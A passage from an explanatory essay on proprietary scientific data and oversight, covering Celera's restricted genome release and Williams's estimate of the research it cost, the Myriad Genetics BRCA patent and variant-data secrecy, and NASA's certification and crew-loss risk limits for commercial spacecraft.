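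Smaglik (2000) reported that Harold Varmus, who had by then left the NIH and advised *Science* on Celera's terms, asked what would happen when an academic also wanted to publish a result without handing over all the data. Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, first welcomed the deal as a way to make more company data public, but later said its terms for private scientists looked unworkable. The public project withdrew its paper from *Science* and published it in *Nature*.

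*Science* maintained that its principle of public deposit had been "fully upheld", according to a statement quoted in *Celera submits genome draft* (*Pharmaceutical Representative*). This is hard to accept, because the data were on Celera's own website, which the company could close, rather than in a public data bank. Kennedy's better argument was that restricted publication beat no publication, but this holds only if Celera would otherwise have walked away. The company conceded a good deal during the negotiations, so *Science* probably had some leverage left, though perhaps not enough to get the data into GenBank.

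### The rice genome

Kennedy called the Celera arrangement "an aberration" in Eugene Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, but would not rule out repeating it. On April 5, 2002, *Science* published two versions of the rice genome, one from a public group and one from the agricultural company Syngenta, which kept its data on its own website. Academics could get the whole genome on a compact disc if they signed a letter saying their research was not for profit, and companies needed a licence to commercialise anything they found. *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (Genome Biology, 2002) reports that both Syngenta and *Science* admitted they had no real means of checking compliance.

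In *The Importance of Rice* (2002), Kennedy wrote that hundreds of millions of people depend on the crop. Kennedy expected the benefits to reach small farmers in poor countries, as well as agricultural scientists and plant breeders, who seldom published in *Science* and might have different standards. "Who should make the rules for them?" Kennedy asked. This explains why the sequence was valuable, but not why it needed special terms, since a plant breeder would have lost nothing if Syngenta had used GenBank. The terms existed because Syngenta had refused to deposit the sequence there. Ron Cantrell, who directed the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, supported the arrangement and said that large companies had been generous in sharing information with institutes like his.

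Rumours of the rice paper had already prompted 20 scientists to write to the journal's editorial advisers in protest. The signatories included Sulston and Waterston, but also Maynard Olson, who had boycotted the Bermuda meeting. Depositing data on publication was an older norm than releasing them daily, and some people who disliked the Bermuda Principles supported it.

The exception did not last long. Later in 2002, Syngenta agreed to give its data to the public rice project, which would merge them into its own sequence and deposit the result (Normile, 2002). The National Academies had meanwhile set up a committee under the biochemist Thomas Cech to study the obligations of authors. The committee's report, *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (National Research Council, 2003), traced its origins to a worry that scientists were abandoning their standards, a worry that had become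 acute with Celera's paper. The committee rejected exceptions and said that authors should deposit data, by the time they publish, in the public repository that their field generally uses. Anything too large to print, it said, should be free to all researchers. It also acknowledged that companies' lack of legal protection for databases was a real obstacle to publication.

*Science* rewrote its instructions to require that readers have all the data needed to "understand, assess, and extend" a paper's conclusions. Including "extend" addressed Birney and Eddy's objection, because Celera's terms had let people check its work but made it hard to build on.

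### Measuring the cost

The protesters expected the restrictions to slow research, but they could only argue from examples. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, found a way to measure the effect. The public project kept sequencing after Celera stopped, and by 2003 it had covered every gene in Celera's 2001 draft. Williams could therefore look up the year in which each gene that Celera had reached first moved from restricted to free access.

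Celera had for some time held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes, about 6 percent, under its terms. For each gene, Williams counted the papers listed in a standard catalogue of links between genes and human traits, including diseases. She also recorded whether anyone had established such a link and whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test using the gene by 2009. She then compared Celera's genes with those the public project first sequenced in the same year, 2001.

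| Outcome | Celera's genes (1,682) | Other genes first sequenced in 2001 (2,851) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.239 | 2.116 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait by 2009 | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| A well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The gap in papers is 2.116 − 1.239 = 0.877 per gene. Multiplying this by 1,682 genes gives about 1,475 lost papers, which Williams rounds down to 1,400. The same calculation for diagnostic tests, 1,682 × 0.024, gives about 40 lost tests.

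These raw gaps overstate the damage. Public laboratories had targeted genes of known medical importance early, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. Scientists had written less about them even before they were sequenced. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000, the gap shrank from 0.877 papers to 0.328, which by the same arithmetic means about 550 lost papers instead of 1,475. The gap in diagnostic tests shrank proportionally less, from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

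Williams summarises the adjusted losses as 20 to 30 percent. The loss in diagnostic tests is within that range, at about 23 percent of the average for all genes, but the loss is closer to 15 percent for papers and about 35 percent for tentative links to a trait.

The adjustment only deals with differences that had already shown up in the literature. Williams therefore also followed each gene from year to year between 2001 and 2009, using this equation:

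papers(*g*, *y*) = constant + gene effect(*g*) + year effect(*y*) + *β* × Celera(*g*, *y*) + error

Here Celera(*g*, *y*) equals 1 in the years when only Celera had sequenced gene *g*, and 0 otherwise. The gene effect accounts for anything permanent about the gene, including how interesting it is to scientists. The year effect accounts for changes that affect all genes, such as a rise in research budgets. So *β* measures how the number of papers on a gene differs while Celera's terms apply to it. Williams estimated *β* at −0.109 papers a year, about 45 percent of the yearly average of 0.244. Celera's terms also lowered the chance that a gene had any known link to a trait by 8.3 percentage points.

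The number of papers rose in the first year of free access and stayed up. If researchers had been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, the number would have jumped and then dropped. This comparison may have its own weakness, because scientists may take a few years to get interested in a newly sequenced gene whatever the terms of access.

Williams's last comparison avoids that problem because it uses only Celera's genes, all of which appeared in 2001. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict the year it was re-sequenced, so the order was close to random. Papers on each group rose in the year it was re-sequenced, and after 2003 the two groups attracted papers at similar rates. But through 2009, a smaller share of the second group had a known link to a trait. The results are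 consistent with each extra year under Celera's terms causing the loss of a year of research that nobody made up later. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in only some of the years, so it is less certain that the loss was permanent than that it occurred.

### Why free access for academics was not enough

Celera's terms did a lot of harm even though academics could use the sequence for free and a company with a good idea for a test could buy a licence. Economic theory predicts that two firms will strike a deal before the research starts if both can profit from it, but Williams's conversations with researchers and Celera's own agreements suggested that licensing usually came afterwards. By then the company with the idea had already spent its money and was in a poor position to bargain. It also had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing tests itself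 and could have copied it.

Academics faced a vaguer deterrent. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Her confusion is understandable, because accounts of Celera's terms differ. The editor who handled the paper at *Science* recalls that academics could commercialise their discoveries without owing Celera anything, whereas Williams writes that any researcher with a commercial purpose needed a licence. Many university scientists had commercial purposes during the biotechnology boom.

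### What the study leaves open

Williams compared what happened to Celera's genes with what would have happened if they had always been in the public domain. This comparison takes Celera's entry into the race as given. Without the company, the public laboratories might have reached those genes, and many others, later than they did. As Williams states explicitly, the study therefore cannot show whether the race was good for research overall.

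Celera's terms restricted access to 1,047 genes for about one year and to 635 for about two, or roughly 2,300 gene-years in total. As a rough comparison, that equals a delay of about a month for each of the other 26,200 genes. If the race brought those genes into the public databases even two months sooner, it more than made up for the restrictions, assuming that a year's delay does the same harm for every gene. The public project brought its finishing date forward by two years, and it would be surprising if the race accounted for less than two months of that.

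Competition sped up the sequencing, but that does not excuse Celera's restrictions, which caused the losses. Williams suggests that a government or charity could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its genes immediately, which would have rewarded the company without delaying anyone else. Agreeing on a price would have been difficult because the two sides were barely speaking.

The drop in papers on Celera's genes also does not necessarily mean that less science was done, because researchers who avoided those genes may have studied others instead. In that case, the loss is the difference in value between the projects they chose and the ones Celera's terms discouraged, and nobody has measured that difference.

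### Patents and contracts

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, found that gene patents, unlike Celera's terms, had on average no quantitatively important effect on later research and commercial investment. They matched the exact sequences claimed in US patent applications to that later work. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They reached the same result with a second approach, which used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, making approval partly a matter of luck.

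The likely explanation is how the two kinds of restriction work. A patent is in some ways the stronger right, because it normally lasts 20 years from filing and binds everyone, including a laboratory that finds the same gene independently. Celera's contract bound only the people who signed it and could not stop the public project from sequencing the same genes. But a patent is published, so anybody can read the sequence and start an experiment, and the owner has to notice and decide to sue. Under a data contract, scientists who reject the terms never see the data, and those who sign cannot put the data into a shared database. Surveys cited by Williams found that trouble getting materials, data and software did change which projects biomedical researchers chose.

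A few cases can also be much more harmful than the average. Myriad Genetics, for example, held patents on the breast cancer genes and also withheld its data on their variants.

### The end of the subscriptions

Celera had applied for patents on genes in its database but received few. At the peak, about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions subscribed to the database, and Celera's revenue reached $121 million in the year to June 2002. By then the company had forced Venter out and turned to developing drugs. It expected revenue of only $29 million to $32 million for the year to June 2005, mainly because subscriptions had run out, according to Pollack's *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* (2005).

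In April 2005 Celera announced that it would close the database and give its contents to GenBank. The data comprised 30 billion bases of human, mouse and rat sequence, mostly raw reads. *Applied Biosystems Assays and Microarray Products Are Now Referenced From Genomic Data* (Technology Networks) lists the underlying files of 65 million sequencing reads, the assembled genomes and seven million common DNA differences. Celera kept some newer information that it was using to develop diagnostic tests.

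Venter had promised to release the data within three years of the paper, so the release came about a year late. Collins called it a "wonderfully generous contribution" and thought the mouse and rat data would be especially useful, because Celera had sequenced different strains from those the public laboratories used. Venter also supported the release and hoped it would encourage other companies holding genome data with "little or no commercial value" to do the same.

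Celera adopted the public norm of releasing data for free only when it no longer paid to charge for access. Nobody forced the company to do so, but the public project had kept releasing the same information for free, and customers gradually stopped paying for Celera's version. Celera's sister company, Applied Biosystems, also had a reason to want the data public. It sold laboratory tests for particular genetic variants and hoped that scientists who could see the data would order more of them. Merck had given away gene fragments for a similar reason ten years earlier. Agres's *Dueling Databases* quotes Collins as saying that it would now be surprising to find any company planning to depend on subscriptions to this sort of basic data.

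### Free data with conditions attached

The public laboratories' own rule of posting sequence every night had meanwhile become a problem for them, because other researchers could analyse the data and publish first. By 1999 the large centres were quarrelling with other researchers over the genomes of the parasites that cause malaria and sleeping sickness. The centres developed an informal agreement under which anyone could use the data but had to wait, or ask permission, before publishing. One Stanford scientist called unauthorised publication plagiarism and fraud. The handling editor at *Science*, who had received the protests about Celera, remarks in *Realities of data sharing using the genome wars as case study* that some of the big sequencers also wanted to have their cake and eat it. The criticism has some merit, though a delay in publishing is a much lighter condition than a licence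 fee.

In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 sequencers, data users, journal editors and funders to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to settle how large biological projects should share their data. They reaffirmed the Bermuda Principles and recommended extending them to all types of sequence data. The NIH's genome institute describes the decision as unanimous, just as official accounts had described the vote in Bermuda. The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) describes the result as a system of "tripartite responsibility" shared by funders, producers and users. Funders would pay for maintaining the data. Producers would release the data at once and publish an early description of the project, saying which analyses they planned to do themselves. Users would cite that description and respect the producers' wish to publish first.

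The agreement set no time limit on the producers' priority and left it to journals to ensure fairness. Some funders later added limits. The NIH's genome institute gave the producers of ENCODE, a catalogue of the working parts of the genome, nine months during which nobody else could publish on their data. In November 2009 it extended the restriction to conference talks and blog posts. In September 2009, researchers had retracted a paper on addiction because one of them had signed an agreement not to publish on its data until later that month.

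In May 2009 a larger meeting in Toronto extended the Fort Lauderdale approach beyond DNA sequence. Its statement, published in *Nature*, encouraged release before publication for any large biological dataset that would serve as a reference for many researchers and whose future users supported early release. It kept the convention that data producers publish the first overall analysis. The norm had spread well beyond the laboratories in the race, but it still relied mostly on good manners and grant conditions. In its data-sharing policy, for instance, the Sanger Institute expects its researchers to honour Fort Lauderdale but accepts that they may sometimes need to delay release to protect intellectual property.

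Concerns about privacy limited the open release of data more than concerns about credit did. The original human sequence was a composite from several anonymous donors, but later projects collected DNA and medical details from thousands of people. Around 2008 geneticists learned that they could sometimes identify an individual even in pooled results, and the NIH and the Wellcome Trust took some data off public websites. The NIH's 2014 policy on genomic data reflects both concerns. Most human data go into databases that researchers must apply to use. The data become available no later than six months after submission, and users may then publish what they like. Under the Fort Lauderdale agreement, users had been expected to let the data's producers publish first, with no fixed time limit.

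More recent rules restrict who may have the data. In January 2025 the NIH began requiring approved users to meet a federal computer security standard. That April it cut off access for institutions in China, Russia and four other countries, and a Justice Department rule took effect that prohibits or restricts deals giving those countries access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans. Unlike the Bermuda Principles, the Justice Department's rule applies to companies regardless of who paid for the sequencing, and it limits sharing instead of requiring it.

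## Myriad Genetics and the breast cancer genes

Myriad Genetics, a company in Salt Lake City, Utah, tested patients for inherited breast cancer risk, and from late 2004 it withheld most of what it learned about their genes. No public project was in a position to collect these data, whereas the public project could reproduce the sequence that Celera restricted. Myriad did not resume sharing the data on any scale until 2023.

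### The race for two genes

In 1990 the American geneticist Mary-Claire King announced that she had traced the high rate of breast cancer in some families to a region of chromosome 17. Her announcement set off an international race to find the gene itself, BRCA1, as *Constructing narratives of heroism and villainy* recounts. Mark Skolnick's group in Utah won in 1994, working with Myriad, which had started in 1991 with public and private money, according to *Commercial Opportunities and Ethical Pitfalls in Personalized Medicine*.

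Michael Stratton, a pathologist at the Institute of Cancer Research in London, thought his new team could not compete to find BRCA1. In *Journeys into the genome of cancer cells* (Stratton, 2013), he recalls looking for a second gene instead, although the evidence that one existed was far from definitive. By 1994 his group and its collaborators had mapped BRCA2 to chromosome 13. Stratton disagreed with Myriad's policy of patenting and monopolising genes, so the two sides raced to identify the gene itself.

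The Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis sequenced the region for Stratton's team. In a press release quoted by Maxson Jones and colleagues, Sanger announced in late 1995, a few months before the meeting that produced the Bermuda Principles, that both centres were posting the preliminary sequence online. Stratton and his colleague Richard Wooster had agreed to this "without delay or prior access", according to the release. They gave up an advantage in the race, because Myriad could read the sequence as soon as they could.

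Stratton's team identified BRCA2 first, at the end of 1995, but Myriad's scientists found it too, and the company obtained US patents on both BRCA1 and BRCA2. One patent claimed any method of detecting an inherited variant in BRCA1, even for research. Participants at the Bermuda meeting often raised the prospect of such patents.

In August 1997 a competitor, OncorMed, received a patent on a standard version of the BRCA1 sequence and sued Myriad for infringing it. Myriad received its own first BRCA1 patent that December and countersued the next day. The two companies settled on secret terms. Myriad also sued the University of Pennsylvania, which quickly agreed to test only its own patients. Nine laboratories withdrew from the US market, according to *After Myriad*, and nobody challenged Myriad's patents in court for a decade.

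### Why one patient's result depends on other patients

Laboratories have found tens of thousands of variants, or differences between people, in BRCA1 and BRCA2. The great majority are harmless, but a few stop the gene from working. A woman who inherits one of these has a 40 to 80 percent chance of developing breast cancer in her lifetime and an 11 to 40 percent chance of ovarian cancer, according to *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories*. She may choose to have her breasts removed as a precaution, so mistaking a dangerous variant for a harmless one, or the reverse, can do great harm.

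Some variants are easy to interpret, such as a small deletion that garbles all of the gene's instructions after it. Others swap one amino acid in the protein for another, and nobody can reliably predict the effect from the sequence alone. Laboratories report these as variants of uncertain significance, and doctors can do little with them.

To find out whether such a variant is harmful, a laboratory has to look at other people who carry it. Suppose a woman with breast cancer has an unfamiliar variant, and her sister also has breast cancer. The sister has a one in two chance of carrying the variant if it is harmless, and certainly carries it if it caused both cancers, so finding it in her favours the harmful explanation by at most two to one. With *n* such relatives the odds reach at most 2^*n* to one, so it takes seven to get past 100 to one. Few families have seven affected relatives available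 for testing, but several families with the same variant may have that many between them.

A variant database makes this pooling possible. The simplest kind lists each variant with a judgement of whether it is harmful. A fuller one also records who carried the variant and what illnesses they and their relatives had. Rare variants are the main difficulty, because any one laboratory may see them only once. In 2015 most rare BRCA variants appeared in only one of the five major American and European databases, according to *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024).

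### When Myriad stopped sharing

In its early years Myriad contributed its variants to the Breast Cancer Information Core, a public database maintained by the NIH's genome institute. It made its last major deposit in November 2004. *The Next Controversy in Genetic Testing* (Cook-Deegan, Conley and colleagues, 2012) provides the most direct evidence of Myriad's motives. Myriad officials told Robert Cook-Deegan, a genome policy researcher at Duke University, that the company had at first had difficulty matching data formats, and that after 2005 it had deliberately kept the data as a trade secret.

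Laboratories contributed to the public database by custom, and one that stopped contributing lost nothing. Journal rules did little to enforce sharing. Researchers with access to Myriad's data up to 2006 published a study of 1,433 uncertain variants and classified 18 as harmful and 100 as neutral. They did not list the sequences of the others or describe their method in enough detail for another laboratory to apply it. Journal rules also did not apply to variants that Myriad never published.

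Insurers had more leverage. By 2012 Myriad had payment agreements with about 2,500 insurers and other payers, but Cook-Deegan and colleagues found no sign that American payers had asked for the underlying data. They suggested that payers refuse to pay for a test unless the laboratory deposited its data publicly, and that regulators require the same before approving a test. The proposal was reasonable, because insurers were paying for interpretations that nobody outside Myriad could check.

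Outsiders could not directly measure Myriad's collection of variants. The company said in 2012 that nearly a million patients had taken its test. A public collection opened in 2016 with 11,923 variants, still fewer than Myriad had.

### What the secrecy cost other laboratories

Myriad told the US Patent and Trademark Office that only 3 percent of its BRCA tests ended in an uncertain result, compared with 20 percent at most European laboratories. The comparison came from a market research report that Myriad cited in its own interest, and other studies found uncertain variants in roughly 7 to 15 percent of high-risk women, so the gap was probably smaller than Myriad suggested. A laboratory can also lower its rate by accepting weaker evidence, so a low rate does not prove accuracy. But Myriad had far more patients to compare, and Cook-Deegan and colleagues thought its private database was probably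 the main reason for its lower rate.

Myriad could also consult the public databases, while nobody else could consult Myriad's. A woman in Malta, where Myriad's patents did not apply, could legally have her genes tested by another laboratory, but that laboratory could not interpret many of the unusual variants. Some French professionals estimated that interpreting a whole genome costs about ten times as much as sequencing it, according to *Big Data Sharing*. *Our Shared Code* reports that as Myriad expanded into Germany, France and other European countries, it advertised its database as a reason to prefer its test.

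The public project re-sequenced all of Celera's genes within about two years, so Celera's customers only had to wait for the public data. Anybody with the money and machines can sequence a genome again and get much the same answer, but a variant database depends on particular patients and their relatives. Myriad's patents sent almost all American patients to a single laboratory, so no one else in the country could build a comparable collection. In 2009 the NIH funded ENIGMA, an international network to interpret uncertain BRCA variants, but it relied on data that others had gathered, and the Myriad data available to it ended in 2006.

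### Myriad's case for keeping the data

Myriad had spent its own money on the collection. When it found an uncertain variant, it tested the patient's relatives for free, which many laboratories did not do, and it changed its classification as evidence came in. *Myriad's Multidisciplinary Approach and Consistent Investment in Variant Classification* (Mundt, McGreevy and colleagues, 2025), written by four of the company's employees, points out that patients can get updated results only if the laboratory keeps investing and stays in business. This is the best argument for letting a company profit from its data.

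Myriad had shared its variants while it had a monopoly on American testing, and the monopoly was paying for the work, so the case does not show that the company needed secrecy. Secrecy was worth more in the long run because patents on the genes, discovered in 1994 and 1995, would expire around 2015, while a trade secret has no expiry date. Much of the research that led to the two genes had relied on public or charitable money, and the data came from patients.

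Myriad's public defence concentrated on accuracy. In December 2014 the company wrote to clinicians to promote its own classification programme in *Variant Classification and Commitment to Patient Care*. A later press release, *Study Finds Wide Gap in Quality of BRCA1/2 Variant Classification*, publicised a study comparing Myriad's results with a common public database. GenomeWeb's *Genomic Variant Data Sharing Gains Support* (2016) reported that some other laboratories also thought public databases were not ready for use in clinical decisions. Such doubts are a good reason not to rely on a public database alone, but they hardly justify withholding data that would improve it.

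*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Myriad had also changed one of its own classifications, downgrading a BRCA variant from harmful to uncertain. The American College of Medical Genetics responded by urging laboratories to share their data, and singled out Myriad. "No company should put their interest above best patient care," the college said, as quoted in *Medical society asks DNA testing companies to share findings in public database* in Becker's Hospital Review.

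### The Supreme Court ends the monopoly

By 2013 Myriad was charging about $4,100 for its most complete BRCA test, up from $2,400 at launch. Meanwhile the cost of reading a whole human genome fell from about $12 million in 2006 to about $1,200 in 2015, less than a third of what Myriad had been charging to test two genes. FORCE, a group for people with inherited cancer risk, complained to the patent office that Myriad's patents had stifled research, made tests harder to interpret and kept the price high.

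On June 13, 2013, in a case that had begun in 2009, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company cannot patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA just because it has isolated it from the body. The Court left in place patents on complementary DNA, a laboratory-made version of a gene without its non-coding stretches. Most genetic tests do not use complementary DNA. An appeals court had already struck down most of the disputed claims on testing methods, relying on a 2012 Supreme Court decision.

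Justice Clarence Thomas announced the ruling just after 10:30 in the morning, and by noon two companies, Ambry and Gene by Gene, were offering BRCA tests. Myriad sued several competitors that July over other claims in its patents, but by February 2015 all the cases had been dismissed or settled. By May 2022, 24 companies offered BRCA tests.

The ruling probably brought forward a change that was already coming. Cheap sequencing had made it practical to test dozens of genes at once, and laboratories would have been reluctant to leave out the two best-known cancer genes for long. One medical director told Cook-Deegan and colleagues, "We were going to do it anyway," but expected an expensive legal fight. The ruling did not affect Myriad's database, and Cook-Deegan remarked at the time that "databases and trade secrets don't expire like patents do."

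### Rebuilding the data in public

The NIH set up ClinVar, a free public archive, in 2013, shortly before the ruling. Laboratories use it to list the variants they have seen and how they classify them. It covers every human gene, and users can see where two laboratories disagree. ClinVar does not hold individual patients' records, because someone might be able to identify the patients.

Under the Sharing Clinical Reports Project, cancer genetics clinics supplied some of Myriad's missing data by collecting the results the company had sent them since 2006 and putting them in ClinVar. Myriad itself classified hundreds of the variants as uncertain, the laboratory director Heidi Rehm says in The Forward's *Genetics Lab Refuses to Share Data*. The project could recover Myriad's conclusions but not the family histories behind them. Clinicians who used Myriad's online system had also agreed not to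 share its data without permission.

Patients also tried to get their data. In 2016 four of them complained to the US government that Myriad had denied them access to their own genetic information, in breach of the federal health privacy rule. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented them and set out their case in its *HIPAA Complaint* (2016). Guerrini, McGuire and Majumder (2017) describe this in *Myriad take two* as a conflict between trade secrecy and a person's right to their own health data. Even a successful claim would release only one patient's data, so rebuilding a database this way would be slow.

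Myriad's competitors contributed most of the rest. Each normally had reason to hoard data, but none could catch up with Myriad alone, so most pooled their variants and competed on price, speed and service. In 2015 Quest Diagnostics, one of the largest American testing companies, founded a shared BRCA database with the French medical research agency Inserm. Quest reported that the project had classified 375 previously uncertain variants within about a year. In 2016 an international alliance for genomic data opened the BRCA Exchange, a public collection that was smaller than Myriad's at first. By March 2024 it held 72,467 variants, six times as many as when it opened.

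### What Myriad shares now

The trade press reported in *Myriad Genetics to Submit Hereditary Cancer Risk Variants to ClinVar in 2023* that the company would resume contributing. Myriad had also announced, in BioUtah's *Myriad Genetics Issues 2022 Environmental Social and Governance Report*, that it was sharing data with cancer registries in California and Georgia. Mundt and colleagues write that Myriad now submits cancer variants to ClinVar every quarter and sent more than 20,000 classifications in 2023 and 2024.

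In April 2024 ClinVar's *Myriad Genetics, Inc* page listed 15,099 submissions, but only 119 for the breast cancer gene BRCA1 and 185 for BRCA2, the other breast cancer gene, compared with 1,549 for APC, a colon cancer gene. Myriad may still have been protecting its most valuable data. But the page also listed only 126 submissions for ATM, another large cancer gene, which Myriad had never monopolised, so the company may not have got round to some genes yet.

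By July 2024 Myriad had submitted 6,716 variants linked to familial breast cancer across all genes, more than any other laboratory except Invitae, according to ClinVar Miner, a University of Utah tool for searching the archive. Myriad classified only 245 of these as uncertain, while Invitae classified 5,541 of its 9,996 that way. Myriad resolves more variants than most laboratories, reporting uncertain BRCA1 variants in 0.3 percent of its tests and uncertain BRCA2 variants in 0.7 percent. But its sharing policy also favours variants it has already resolved. Myriad promises to submit every new variant that could affect treatment and every variant it reclassifies, but says only that it includes "other variants" too. Other laboratories most need to know about additional carriers when a variant is uncertain.

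Myriad also keeps private the patient histories it uses to classify variants. Its software compares the personal and family histories of people who carry an uncertain variant with those of people who carry a known harmful variant and people who carry none. The company attributes 60 percent of its reclassifications to this and other in-house tools. ClinVar does not accept data on individual patients, so it would not publish those histories even if Myriad offered them.

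## NASA and the companies that fly its astronauts

NASA demanded more from its suppliers than the insurers that paid for Myriad's tests for years without asking for the data behind them. When it began buying rides to the International Space Station from private companies, it wrote its safety rules into the contracts, which SpaceX and Boeing both signed, and kept the right to reject any spacecraft that failed them. NASA certified SpaceX's capsule in 2020. Boeing's capsule took two astronauts to the station in 2024 but returned without them, and NASA still had not certified it in late 2026.

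### From owning spacecraft to buying rides

NASA owned the Space Shuttle and decided how to build, fly and repair it. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 with seven astronauts aboard, the government decided to retire the fleet once the International Space Station was complete. NASA planned to replace it with its own new capsule, Orion, launched on a new rocket, Ares I. In 2009 a panel advising the White House found that Ares I was unlikely to carry anyone before 2017, and the next year President Obama proposed cancelling the programme. Congress kept Orion for journeys beyond Earth orbit, ordered a bigger rocket to launch it, and left trips to the station to private companies.

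For almost nine years after the last Shuttle flight in July 2011, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian Soyuz capsules. Russia charged between $21 million and $82 million for each round trip, according to a 2016 audit summarised in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*. The price later reached $90 million, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* by NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

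NASA awarded its first private cargo contracts in 2008 and contracts to fly crews in September 2014. Boeing received $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion, according to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of a June 2026 audit. The contracts had a fixed price, so each company paid for its own overruns. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on its contract, New Space Economy reports. By contrast, NASA built Orion under the older "cost-plus" system, in which the government covers the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Boeing and SpaceX also kept ownership of their vehicles and sold NASA flights as a service.

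SpaceX and Boeing both agreed to be ready by 2017 and missed the date. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts on May 30, 2020, and Boeing's Starliner followed on June 5, 2024. NASA's Orion first flew with a crew in April 2026, when the Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon. Orion has to survive a much faster re-entry than the other two, so the dates are not a fair measure of efficiency. But NASA originally meant Orion to serve the space station too, and SpaceX was doing that job six years before Orion first carried a crew.

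SpaceX could not ignore NASA's rules the way Celera had ignored the public genome project's, because NASA was its customer as well as its rival. NASA had paid for much of Crew Dragon's development and was buying most of the seats.

### How NASA certifies a spacecraft

No statute gave NASA the power to certify private spacecraft. Its policy required human rating only for vehicles it developed itself, and NASA described certifying a company's transport service as a significant departure from its past practice. According to *NASA needs to qualify, not certify. commercial space stations*, an opinion piece in the online magazine *The Space Review*, Congress has authorised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to license private spaceflight but has never authorised NASA to certify it. Under the FAA's rules, passengers who are not NASA astronauts accept the risk by giving informed consent. NASA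 decided that consent was not enough protection for its own employees, so it made certification a condition of its contracts.

The process runs roughly as follows:

1. NASA publishes its requirements. The list for commercial crew vehicles, issued in December 2010, covers the technical standards a vehicle has to meet and the evidence a company has to supply. Some requirements concern backup systems, and others concern a way for the crew to escape a failing rocket.
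2. The company designs the vehicle and estimates the chance that a mission will kill or permanently disable somebody on board. NASA compares the estimate with a ceiling in the contract.
3. The company tests the vehicle on the ground, then flies it to the station without a crew, and then flies it with NASA astronauts as test pilots.
4. NASA's engineers check the evidence for each requirement. They can accept it, ask for more or grant an exception.
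5. NASA certifies the whole system, and the company may begin selling regular flights. Before each launch NASA reviews the vehicle again and can still refuse to fly.

Each certificate covers one kind of trip. In 2010 a spokesman told Spaceflight Now that NASA avoided calling the vehicles "human-rated" because people might think they were safe to fly to the Moon.

The *Space Review* piece argues that these demands added time and cost, and so prolonged the payments to Russia. This is partly true. SpaceX had wanted Crew Dragon to land on its engines, but switched to parachutes because engine landings would have been slow and expensive to certify. Parachutes then caused the longest delay, up to 18 months by the company's account. But NASA, SpaceX and Boeing had all been relying on an Apollo-era assumption about the loads on parachute lines, which tests showed was wrong. Without the tests, they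 would probably have learned this later, with astronauts aboard.

### What 1 in 270 means

The contracts capped the risk of losing a crew at 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission to the station, including launch and re-entry. NASA also set separate limits of 1 in 500 for launch and 1 in 500 for re-entry, so that a company could not offset a dangerous landing with a very safe launch, according to an interview in Boing Boing (2011). A vehicle that only just met both limits would have a combined risk of about 1 in 250, already over the 1 in 270 cap, so companies had to do better than 1 in 500 in at least one phase to leave room for the risk of seven months in orbit. The biggest threat over those months is space debris, which can damage the heat shield while the capsule is at the station.

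If each flight has a probability *p* of losing its crew, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table compares the contract's limit with the Shuttle's risk at the end of the program, which *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* gives as 1 in 90.

| Number of flights | Chance of at least one loss at 1 in 270 | Chance at 1 in 90 |
|---|---|---|
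| 1 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 31% | 67% |
| 270 | 63% | 95% |

At a risk of 1 in 270 per flight, the chance of at least one fatal accident passes 50 percent at about the 187th flight. That limit is a third of the Shuttle's risk but still far higher than an airliner's.

Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions for NASA by June 2026 without losing anyone. That record is reassuring but cannot confirm the estimate, because a capsule with a true risk of 1 in 20 would still have a 54 percent chance of completing 12 flights safely. NASA has to rely on calculations, which include only the failures engineers have thought of. Before *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some NASA managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers working on it put it at 1 in 100.

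Meeting even the calculated limit was hard. In May 2017 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent group that Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, warned that neither company had met it and that both might fail to. A NASA official later said she expected both to meet the target or come close, according to *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*. By Crew Dragon's first crewed flight, NASA's estimate was 1 in 276, just inside the limit. Bob Behnken and Doug Hurley, who flew it, told reporters that they accepted the risk but did not think a single number could capture it, SpaceNews reported.

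### SpaceX's fuelling plan and the 2019 explosion

SpaceX chills its propellants far below their boiling points to make them denser, so that more fits in the tanks. It has to load them in about the last 35 minutes before launch, before they warm up, so the astronauts must already be in the capsule. NASA had always fuelled its rockets before the crew boarded. In December 2015 Thomas Stafford, a former Apollo commander who chaired a NASA advisory committee, wrote to the agency that SpaceX's plan went against safety criteria more than 50 years old. The following September, a Falcon 9 rocket exploded on its launch pad during fuelling for a test, destroying the satellite on top.

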